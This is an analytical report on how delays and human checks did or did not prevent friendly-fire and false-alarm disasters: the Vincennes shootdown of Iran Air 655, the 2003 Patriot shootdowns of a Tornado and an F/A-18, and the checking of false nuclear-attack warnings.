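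The operator had read the reply on a small indicator, separate from the main display, that shows only replies from within a chosen band of distance called the range gate. When the operator selected the aircraft just after take-off, the gate lay over Bandar Abbas, and it stayed there as the aircraft flew away. For almost 90 seconds, the operator had the airliner selected while the gate still covered the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could have answered the query. A signal from the ground would not normally carry that far over the horizon, but that day a layer of air near the sea surface was trapping radio waves and extending their range. This explanation is probable but remains unproven because nobody identified the aircraft that replied.

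Moving the gate onto the aircraft and repeating the query would have revealed the mismatch. One operator repeated the query after hearing the F-14 report and got only a Mode III reply. Aegis, which queried tracks automatically every minute, also recorded only Mode III. The label still stayed on the screen, and no procedure required anyone to withdraw an identification when the evidence for it failed to reappear.

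The timetable check failed because the flight was late. The airline listing showed Flight 655 leaving at 06:20, and the aircraft on the radar had taken off at 06:47. Controllers ashore could have identified it at once, since they had cleared the flight and were talking to its pilot. But American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for civilian frequencies, which they kept on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more. The crew therefore could not get the best independent confirmation available that morning in the time they had to decide.

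Several of the checks that the crew did make could not tell an airliner from an attacker. The *Vincennes* broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency, although the command's own briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. It broadcast four more on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to it, being busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers, and that the wording of such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. Rogers also ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would normally notice that, but airliners do not carry the equipment to detect it. (The officer responsible kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the tapes show no radar assigned to the target until after Rogers had turned the firing key.)

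Even the captain's reason for holding fire at 20 miles had this weakness. Rogers wanted to detect radar emissions from the aircraft before acting on the F-14 report, but the ship's sensors picked up none. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the airliner's weather radar was hard to detect at that angle, so the lack of emissions was consistent with both. An attacker and an airliner would have produced nearly the same results on all these tests, so waiting for the results would have had no value.

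The altitude error was different because an officer could have caught it by checking a display. When the aircraft came within 15 miles, the petty officer who coordinated track information began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed continuously. The captain's chief adviser on air defence sat beside Rogers with a readout of the aircraft's altitude in front of him, and Crist faulted him for passing on the report without looking. A reading above 12,000 feet would have contradicted the reported descent, since the aircraft had been reported at 11,000 feet moments earlier. Between 20 and 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which was enough time to check the readout.

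Crew members on the ship's radios were also broadcasting correct altitudes. In successive warnings to the aircraft on the distress frequencies, they gave its height as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. Anybody who compared those warnings would have known that it was climbing.

Three people or groups could have offered a second opinion. The first was the task force commander, who agreed that Rogers could fire at 20 miles if the ship warned the aircraft first. The commander's data link was not working, so he had only a voice report that the *Vincennes* had found an F-14, and no evidence of his own to check it against.

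Next, an officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing at 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. More than two minutes remained, but nobody took the matter further.

The third was the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, which was tracking the aircraft on its own radar. Two of its operators identified the contact as a regular Iranian airliner and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Its captain had already judged the aircraft no threat and turned to something else. That judgement rested partly on the aircraft's path, which would not bring it close to the *Sides*, so it did not fully apply to the *Vincennes*. But the altitude on the *Sides*'s screens was relevant to both ships, and a short question to the *Sides* would have given the *Vincennes* an independent reading of about 11,000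 feet and rising.

### Were the errors decisive?

Crowe, reviewing the investigation for the Secretary of Defense, argued that correcting the mistakes would probably have changed nothing. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained an assumed enemy, and Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Without the Mode II reply, the crew would have known only that the aircraft was sending a code any attacker could send. An attacker might also hide in a civilian corridor, and these corridors covered more than half the Gulf. Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling, but noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still dive on the ship. He held that Rogers could suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and "the proof never came." In his view, the important facts were that it was unidentified, had left a military airfield during a gun battle,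 was flying straight at the ship and would not answer.

If Crowe was right, no check on the list above would have saved the airliner. But the argument depends on requiring proof that the aircraft was harmless. Nothing the crew could observe in four minutes would have provided that proof, so a captain who required it would have fired whatever the checks showed. Whether to require it is a judgement about how much risk a warship should accept, which the dispute over the evidence doesn't settle.

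Crowe also discounted the clues one at a time, though he conceded that some were meaningful only in combination. Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. These were not fully independent, because an attacker posing as an airliner might both fly in the corridor and send a civilian code. A steady climb to 13,500 feet is harder to explain as part of that disguise, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

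Crist agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the information available, but thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Both criticized parts of the crew's performance but found no culpable conduct, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the one administrative censure Crist had issued, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

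Crist and Fogarty's argument is somewhat stronger. Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence was missing, so he had not made up his mind. The main new information he heard between then and the firing order was that the aircraft had turned into an attack profile and was diving at increasing speed. If he had heard instead that it was climbing through 12,000 feet and sending only a civilian code, the case for firing would have been weaker than the one he had just found insufficient. He might still have fired at 10 miles, because time was running out and the aircraft remained silent.

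The useful delay here would have been to require a named officer to read the altitude and IFF code off the screen before the captain fired. Crowe doubted that the error mattered, but he recommended a very similar check, in which one of the air defence officers would confirm or reject important reports, particularly those that arrive as the captain nears the firing point. A timed 30-second pause alone would probably have brought more shouted reports of a descent.

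This lesson applies only partly to newer systems. On the *Vincennes*, people misreported the machine's correct data, so looking at the screen was a good check. If a learned classifier had supplied the mistaken F-14 label, the crew would have had to check it with the *Sides* or the controllers ashore.

### How a climb became a descent

Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit the situation they expect. The crew expected an F-14 attack. Once the aircraft was labelled an F-14, the petty officer seems to have treated every later reading as part of an attack, and used every gap on the circuit to remind the senior officers about the aircraft. Several people remembered hearing the ship's intelligence staff announce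 an F-14, but the staff denied doing so. Four crew members believed that the aircraft had descended. Crowe noted that they might not have reached that belief independently, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

Some of the testimony may reflect faulty memory more than faulty perception. Crew members recalled that the airliner was at 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched. It passed through about that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea.

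Other explanations put more weight on the equipment. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook it for altitude. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes Captain Kristen Dotterway's later proposal that track numbers were mixed up. The *Vincennes* first called the airliner track 4474. The *Sides* was reporting the same aircraft as track 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The old number was then reassigned to an American military aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator who asked for the latest figures on 4474 would have received the military aircraft's figures instead of the airliner's.

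The tapes lend this some support. A *Vincennes* console selected the new track 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 to 450 knots, while the airliner never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a data-link error in which two aircraft carry the same number at once, but an operator could still have called up the old number.

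The right design for a delay depends on what caused the error. If the crew saw what they expected to see, the best check would come from somebody who had not heard the F-14 report. If they confused range with altitude, a clearer display might have been enough. If they were using the old track number, looking again would have repeated the error unless they first checked which aircraft the number referred to. Ding reports that later studies favoured information overload and awkward displays over collective bias as explanations. Poor displays and bias can also combine, since people are more likely to see what they expect when a display is hard to read.

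Critics also fault Rogers for decisions he made well before the airliner took off. He led the ship into a close-range fight with the gunboats, during which it entered Iranian territorial waters, and the fight occupied most of the attention he could have given the aircraft. In his defence, Fogarty found that the boats had fired first and then approached the American ships.

Rogers had also reorganised his air defence team for the Gulf, moving his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and giving that officer a radio circuit to run as well. The inexperienced replacement at the air defence coordinator's console was the officer who kept pressing the wrong buttons. Crist judged the change reasonable at the time, but concluded that it had removed a double check on the operators' reports. That check would have taken no extra time on the day.

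The crew's training had a similar gap. In an exercise off the Philippines that May, they had to pick out attacking aircraft from other traffic. They did so mainly with Mode IV, a military IFF mode that identifies friendly forces but cannot distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some targets fly like airliners and send civilian codes.

### Ding's argument about software

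Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but Ding argues that the design was part of the problem. Scholars of military accidents usually draw on one of two theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both very complex and so tightly linked that small faults spread quickly. According to the theory of high reliability organisations, experienced, safety-minded crews can prevent them. Ding objects that both theories cover a system only after it enters service, when most of the decisions that affect its safety are years old.

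The American military traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence. The people who will use the system try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways:

- Displays turn out confusing.
- Developers do not learn how crews will really use the system, so hazards stay hidden.
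- When testers do find a hazard, it is too late to fix it.

For Aegis, Ding relies mainly on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar equipment. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He argued for this to the point of screaming at his boss, but lost. Operators instead had to subtract altitudes read at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held a single meeting of a few hours, which was inadequate for designing a display.

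This complicates Crist's criticism of the adviser who did not look at the readout. One glance would have shown the aircraft's altitude, which would have been informative if it was well above 11,000 feet. To see that the aircraft was climbing, the adviser would have needed two readings and a moment to compare them. The captain had even less information, because the large screens in front of him could not show current altitude.

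Ding also cites a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits American government programmes. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews held before the shootdown, which hindsight cannot have shaped. The auditors found that Aegis tests had taken place on land without live missiles, and that crews in sea trials could often work out when and from where a test attack would come. Fogarty's recommendations also suggest that Aegis had shortcomings. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending".

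The evidence is good that the display contributed to the accident, but weaker that the waterfall method caused the bad display. That second claim rests heavily on one engineer's memory, and in that account somebody with combat experience was present, raised the right objection and was overruled. Earlier trials with more sailors might have strengthened Jaffe's case, but a programme can hold such trials and still ignore the results. A better display also would not have addressed Crowe's point that the aircraft remained unidentified and was still coming.

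### What the Navy tried next

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins and colleagues present it as a reaction to both the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*, so its researchers had to reduce each error without making the other more likely. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the task is hard because a full assessment of a contact would use about a dozen variables, and most of their ranges overlap. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible one. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes between those heights, where altitude alone is little help in judging a threat and it is more useful to know whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

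The researchers first studied how crews judge contacts in practice. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87% of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation involved feature matching, which means comparing what they saw with patterns they already knew. Only 12% involved building an explanation for evidence that did not fit. When choosing what to do, officers recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Feature matching is fast and usually works, but it fails when a few early features match the wrong pattern. On the *Vincennes*, those features were a military IFF code and a military airfield.

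In simulator tests with ordinary equipment, experienced teams made many of the same mistakes as the *Vincennes* crew. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. These teams were not in danger or fighting a gun battle, which suggests that combat stress was not the whole explanation.

The researchers then built a display to counter these errors. It plots each contact's past altitude and distance, so that a climb appears as a rising line, and an arrow beside the altitude shows the current trend. One panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions an officer must accept to believe it. For Flight 655, that panel might have set the lone Mode II reply against the climb and the civilian code. Another panel shows which responses the crew has made and when the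 rest are due. The designers deliberately left the decision to the officers.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with the display and two without, and every scenario contained many contacts, some of them highly ambiguous. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when those contacts may have become obvious anyway. They talked less to exchange basic data, and they were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings with the display as without it.

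These results are better evidence about preventing another *Stark* than another *Vincennes*. Teams recognised real threats sooner and defended themselves in time, but the published results do not include a count of wrongful shots. The officers rated the evidence panel highly as a safeguard against firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not measure that effect and could not separate one panel's contribution from another's. The clearest benefit is the time saved. An officer who can see at a glance that an aircraft is climbing no longer has to ask for its altitude twice over a crowded circuit and subtract, so the check can be done in the last 20 seconds.

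## Why did the delay added to Patriot batteries in 2003 fail?

On March 22, 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. Commanders responded by adding a deliberate delay, keeping launchers on standby so that people could recheck a track before anything fired. Ten days later, a battery operating under this rule shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. The rule had left the computer in automatic mode, so when an officer ordered the launchers prepared, they fired.

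### A jet that descended like a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, the battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

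The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, partly blames the classification criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) adds that the pilot was making a combat landing, staying high until close to the base and then diving towards the runway. The Patriot crew could have typed in narrower criteria by hand if headquarters had sent them.

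Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder did not reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There is no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The battery could also have queried it in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but the battery's crew had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them might not have helped, since a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could also have disabled Mode 1.

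The crew also could not easily ask anyone else to identify the Tornado. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy judges that this relay was too slow for headquarters to identify the aircraft in time.

Sources disagree about how much time the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how the system's designers had treated its operators, says less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Simply waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft, without anyone having to look for new evidence. That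 was realistic if the crew had a minute, but may not have been if they had less than 10 seconds.

American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired first

On March 24, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, which damaged its radar but hurt nobody. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and "did the right thing".

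The pilot was in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A warning device had indicated a threat, the rules allowed self-defence, and waiting could have been fatal if the threat was real. The incident also shows that one false alarm can lead to another. Once Patriot had killed a friendly crew, pilots had reason to fear any Patriot radar that locked on to them. Lieutenant Nathan White, who later died in the F/A-18, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

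### What the standby order changed

About 12 hours before the Tornado was hit, a Patriot crew failed to stop an automatic launch against a track that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the log: "Missile fired before they could override." Commanders therefore had good reason to want a safeguard that worked without anyone having to react.

Commanders added the delay at the launchers. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, a battery could stay in automatic mode but would not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley's explanation of Patriot's design suggests that commanders improvised this way because automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way.

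The engagement mode and the launcher status were separate settings, and the result depended on both:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Fires only if a person authorises it |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Fires unless a person stops it |

The standby order changed the launcher status but left the engagement mode, the criteria for classifying tracks and the evidence on the screen the same. The computer detected objects, labelled them and selected targets as before.

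On April 2, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired at it. In semi-automatic mode, the order would only have prepared the launchers, and somebody would still have had to authorise a launch. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

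The table shows why this mistake was easy to make. While the launchers are on standby, a battery in automatic mode behaves like one in semi-automatic mode, because neither fires. The difference appears only when the launchers become ready, which is too late to learn about it. The people who had to know the mode were also in a different place from the people whose equipment was set to it.

The order also changed what would happen if no one acted. Until then the battery would have held fire, but once the launchers were ready, the computer would fire. The second look had to take place before the order, but the tactical director seems to have expected to take it afterwards. If commanders had switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire after the launchers were ready, though this would have delayed firing at a real missile by some seconds.

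Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so one safeguard remained. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called it hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. U.S. Central Command later announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

In other accounts, people played a more direct part in the launch. According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings cites a Center for Naval Analyses report in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If somebody knowingly approved the shot, the main cause was uncritical trust in the computer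 rather than confusion over modes.

Hawley's account of the sequence is probably more reliable, because he had studied the boards' documents and interviewed people with knowledge of the events. It also matches an earlier account by Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cites unnamed sources who said that the order to bring up the launchers set off an automated launch before the crew could check the target's data. Central Command may have described the same order by its effect. Nobody can confirm the sequence, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

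### Would a second look have found the error?

Even if the tactical director had understood the modes and used the standby period to examine the track, the available evidence would have looked strong. One battery had reported a missile to the command centre, which then labelled the track as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, also detected the track and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Central Command, these reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs's sources say the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's own position.

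The agreement between the batteries and the command centre was not independent confirmation, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and the command centre was working from their reports.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, has proposed a way in which neighbouring batteries could have caused the false tracks. Radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return. If a pulse from a second, similar radar bounces off the same aircraft, the first radar may mistake it for a late echo of its own pulse and place a "ghost" behind the real aircraft. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Leaving aside the small difference in the two pulses' paths, the error in distance is

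300,000 km per second × 0.0001 seconds ÷ 2 = 15 km

Because the radar beam points upwards, a ghost farther along the same line also appears higher than the aircraft. For certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol's explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* is an inference that relies on estimated battery positions. Hawley reports that investigators later attributed the F/A-18's false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, which fits Postol's explanation but does not confirm the specific mechanism he proposed.

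If Postol is right, a second look at the same display might have repeated the error. Riggs's sources said that one tab would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but for a ghost of this kind it would have shown a missile's speed. Asking the next battery would not have been much better, since its radar could have been producing the ghost. The crew needed a source outside the Patriot network, such as the radar aircraft tracking friendly flights.

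However, a battery about 100 miles farther south had more time that night when the symbol for White's flight leader, still flying the other F/A-18, also changed from unknown to ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. This is the most direct evidence from 2003 that a delay could work, although it rests on one reporter's unnamed sources. It also suggests that the data could expose at least some false tracks, perhaps because they become less convincing as the aircraft moves.

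A false track could be deadly even at some distance from any aircraft. Hawley explains that the newer PAC-3 interceptor turns on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile where there was none and found White's jet. Postol describes a separate fault in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He argues that interceptors should search only a limited area, but that in two cases they made large course corrections to reach friendly aircraft. On either account, the interceptor itself selected the final target after launch, so no delay before launch could affect that selection.

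### Why crews trusted the label

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so a crew that recognized a target as an aircraft would have known it was almost certainly friendly. But the computer labeled the aircraft an "anti-radiation missile" or a "ballistic missile". A missile heading for the battery was hostile by definition, and the crew had little reason to consider how rare real attacks were.

The Defense Science Board found that this problem went well beyond two crews. It concluded that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Over the war's 41,000 coalition sorties, about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause a shootdown. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft also shared much less information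 than people assumed, and the board said a battery could be "very much alone".

The board's other main criticism was of how the Army operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that a heavy missile attack would have required. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

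Hawley traces the trust to the 1970s. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic there to hit, and the risk of a false alarm seemed small compared with the risk of a nuclear strike. Early studies, including Hawley's own, found automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions said not to use it. Attitudes changed after Patriot appeared to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army then gave crews less training and used less experienced crews. Hawley describes the Army's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

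The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They watched a screen for long, uneventful hours and then had seconds to find a rare error.

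Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a stake in being proved right. But operational tests before the war also showed that Patriot misclassified tracks. An internal Army report, which Riggs quotes, says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody told the units in Kuwait.

The soldiers knew that the computer could be wrong but had no reliable way to tell when, so blind trust does not fully explain the F/A-18 shootdown. The battery that fired had been seeing false tracks for weeks. Before the war, Riggs watched a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" because an apparent missile was a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, and Riggs's sources said that the track on April 2 did not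 resemble any of the earlier ones.

The next day, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while it was out of contact with headquarters. The crew had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft, so holding fire was the right decision, but the crew would have missed an attack if one of them had been a real missile.

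### How the Navy used similar automation

The Navy's Aegis system can also fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) finds that Aegis and Patriot have similar capabilities but that the Navy and Army chose opposite ways to use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred to have people decide and assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

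Aegis also let crews automate some steps without automating others. Separate settings controlled automatic IFF queries, the labelling of tracks and the removal of false tracks. In another setting, the computer identified threats but left the firing to the crew. In yet another, it fired by itself. An Aegis crew could therefore let the computer handle the early steps quickly and keep more time for the decision to fire. Patriot had a similar semi-automatic mode, but the Army did not make it the default.

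The two services also taught different attitudes to the equipment. In a 1991 training document, the Navy warned that a missing IFF reply might well mean faulty equipment, and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, which was sensible if there was time. If time was short, crews were to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a Tornado that sent no IFF reply might not have fared any better near a ship.

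Kahn and colleagues accept that the Navy's approach can fail, since the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship. Its crew misreported an altitude that the computer had right, whereas Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from their computer. Giving people more control protects against computer errors but leaves more room for human ones. The accidents are too few, and the conditions too different, to show which service had the safer policy.

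After the war, the Army moved somewhat towards the Navy's model. Two people in a van had been running each battery's engagements. The Army now began testing a larger coordination centre at battalion level, similar in concept to the one on an Aegis cruiser. When Hawley observed the 2006 test of this centre and new software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", partly because the crews lacked adequate training.

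### The nine missiles

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success, based on observations by other sensors. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

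This record has some limits. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other missiles that Iraq fired at American forces and Kuwait. Critics were also wary of the Army's figures because it had greatly overstated Patriot's success in 1991. But the board was independent of the Army and severely criticised Patriot on other points, so its count deserves some weight.

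Ballistic missiles leave very little time for human judgement. According to a timeline in Postol's slides, the Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile, hits three to four minutes after launch. Radar doesn't have a good track for about the first minute, and alerting the troops takes more time, which leaves them 30 to 45 seconds of warning. Despite his criticism, Hawley considers the engagement process too complex and too fast for people to control each step, and a high level of automation clearly necessary when many missiles arrive together. Operators who distrusted the computer and insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed.

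The nine missiles of 2003 came over a month, not in the mass attack that automatic mode was meant for, so they are not evidence that Patriot had to remain in automatic mode throughout the war. But commanders could not have known beforehand how few there would be, and intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area where White was shot down.

After White's death, the Air Force imposed a much stronger delay. Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority. This put a human decision between the computer's label and the launch, which the standby order had failed to do. But Hawley points out that ballistic missile attacks often develop too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, and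 by luck there were no more missiles to intercept.

The Army's later rules require a human decision before crews fire at aircraft, but crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and, as Brookings notes, anti-radiation missiles. The rules therefore don't protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for one of these missiles. Patriot had labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

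## How were false warnings of nuclear attack caught in time?

A Patriot crew in 2003 had at most a minute to question the label on its screen, and the nearest battery it could ask used the same kind of radar. Officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack between 1979 and 1995 were usually better able to check them, because a missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive and two very different kinds of sensor are used to detect it.

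### Satellites, radars and telephone conferences

Warning satellites look for infrared light from a rocket's hot exhaust, but sunlight reflected from clouds also contains infrared, so designers need a way to distinguish the two. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that American sensors use only narrow bands of wavelength in which water vapour and carbon dioxide emit and absorb light. The exhaust is full of both gases and glows in those bands, while the cold lower atmosphere absorbs most of the reflected sunlight. The same air hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, about a minute after launch. The satellite scans the visible side of the earth every 10 seconds, and a bright spot that does not move between scans is probably not a missile.

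Radars bounce radio waves off a missile once it rises above their horizon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, calls the use of both satellites and radars a "fundamental and critical design feature". Each can independently confirm the other's warning because their errors have different causes. A sunlit cloud can look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but it does not produce a missile's radar track. In 1960 echoes from the moon caused a false detection by a radar in Greenland, but the moon has no exhaust for a satellite to detect.

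Checking a satellite warning against radar meant waiting through roughly half of the missiles' flight. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles, and the northern radars gave about 15.

In 1980 most American warning data went to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. The satellites and the main radar system for detecting missiles launched from submarines also sent their data directly to all four posts.

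The four posts assessed possible attacks in a series of telephone conferences, each involving more senior people. A Missile Display Conference connected the duty officers. If the threat looked possible, a Threat Assessment Conference added people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to help forces survive. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980, another 147 about possible threats to North America, four threat assessment conferences and no attack conferences. None of these events was an attack, so the early stages kept thousands of false alarms from reaching senior leaders.

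William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined one of the four threat assessments at four in the morning on October 3, 1979. A West Coast radar had reported, with "high confidence", that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he called it chilling to hear NORAD repeat those words and "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

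### What launch on warning requires

Launch on warning appeals to planners because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets. A government that waits for the first explosions may lose many of those missiles, along with the command posts that would order their launch. But firing earlier means relying on sensors alone, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back.

Suppose a president wants radar confirmation before firing, and the radars give 15 minutes' warning. If officers need 4 minutes to assess the data and reach the president, and sending the order and launching take another 5, the time left to decide is

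15 − 4 − 5 = 6 minutes

The 4 and the 5 are illustrative, but the answer is realistic. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that Brzezinski expected a president to have three to seven minutes to decide. A president who acted on satellite data alone would gain 10 to 15 minutes but lose the independent confirmation. If a submarine fired the missile from near the coast, there may be too little time to decide with or without that confirmation.

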